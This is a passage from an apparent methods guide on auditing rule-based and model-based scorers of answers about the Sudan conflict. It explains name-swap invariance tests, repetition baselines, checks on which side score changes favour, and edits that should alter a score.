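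A fixed rule may seem certain to give an answer the same score when only a name changes, but it can fail in several ways. A rule that identifies sources from a list of news outlets might recognize "Reuters counted 60 dead" but find no source if Reuters is replaced with Radio Dabanga, a Sudanese outlet that isn't on the list. Such a rule would be unfair to any engine that relies on local reporting. A word list that counts "justice" and "equality" as favourable might change an answer's score because it mentions the Justice and Equality Movement, an armed group from Darfur. If a rule divides the number of loaded words by the total number of words, replacing "the RSF" with "the Sudanese Armed Forces" slightly lowers the result because the new name is longer.

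She can easily fix these failures by extending the list of outlets and replacing every armed group's name with a one-word placeholder before she counts.

The check needs a baseline, because the coder's scores can change even when the text doesn't. Suppose a researcher has the coder score 60 answers about Sudan for even-handedness, twice each, and six scores change. She then swaps the RSF and the army throughout each answer, and 21 scores change. That is about 15 more changes than repetition alone would produce.

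She also checks the direction of the changes by comparing the version of each pair in which the army is the attacker with the version in which the RSF is. If the first version scores 0.4 points lower on average, the coder treats criticism of the army as less balanced than the same criticism of the RSF. If the average difference is close to zero, the exchange has made the scores less stable without favouring either side. Like the earlier name swaps, this test works for tone but not for accuracy.

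A scorer that gave every answer a 3 would pass every invariance test, so the auditor should also make edits that ought to change the score. If she deletes "according to the health ministry" from an answer that names no other source, both scorers should switch from "yes" to "no". If she changes "killed" to "slaughtered" for one army's attacks only, the even-handedness score should fall and the difference in loaded words should rise. A coder that reacts to the exchanged names but not to "slaughtered" is responding to who is fighting instead of how the answer describes them.
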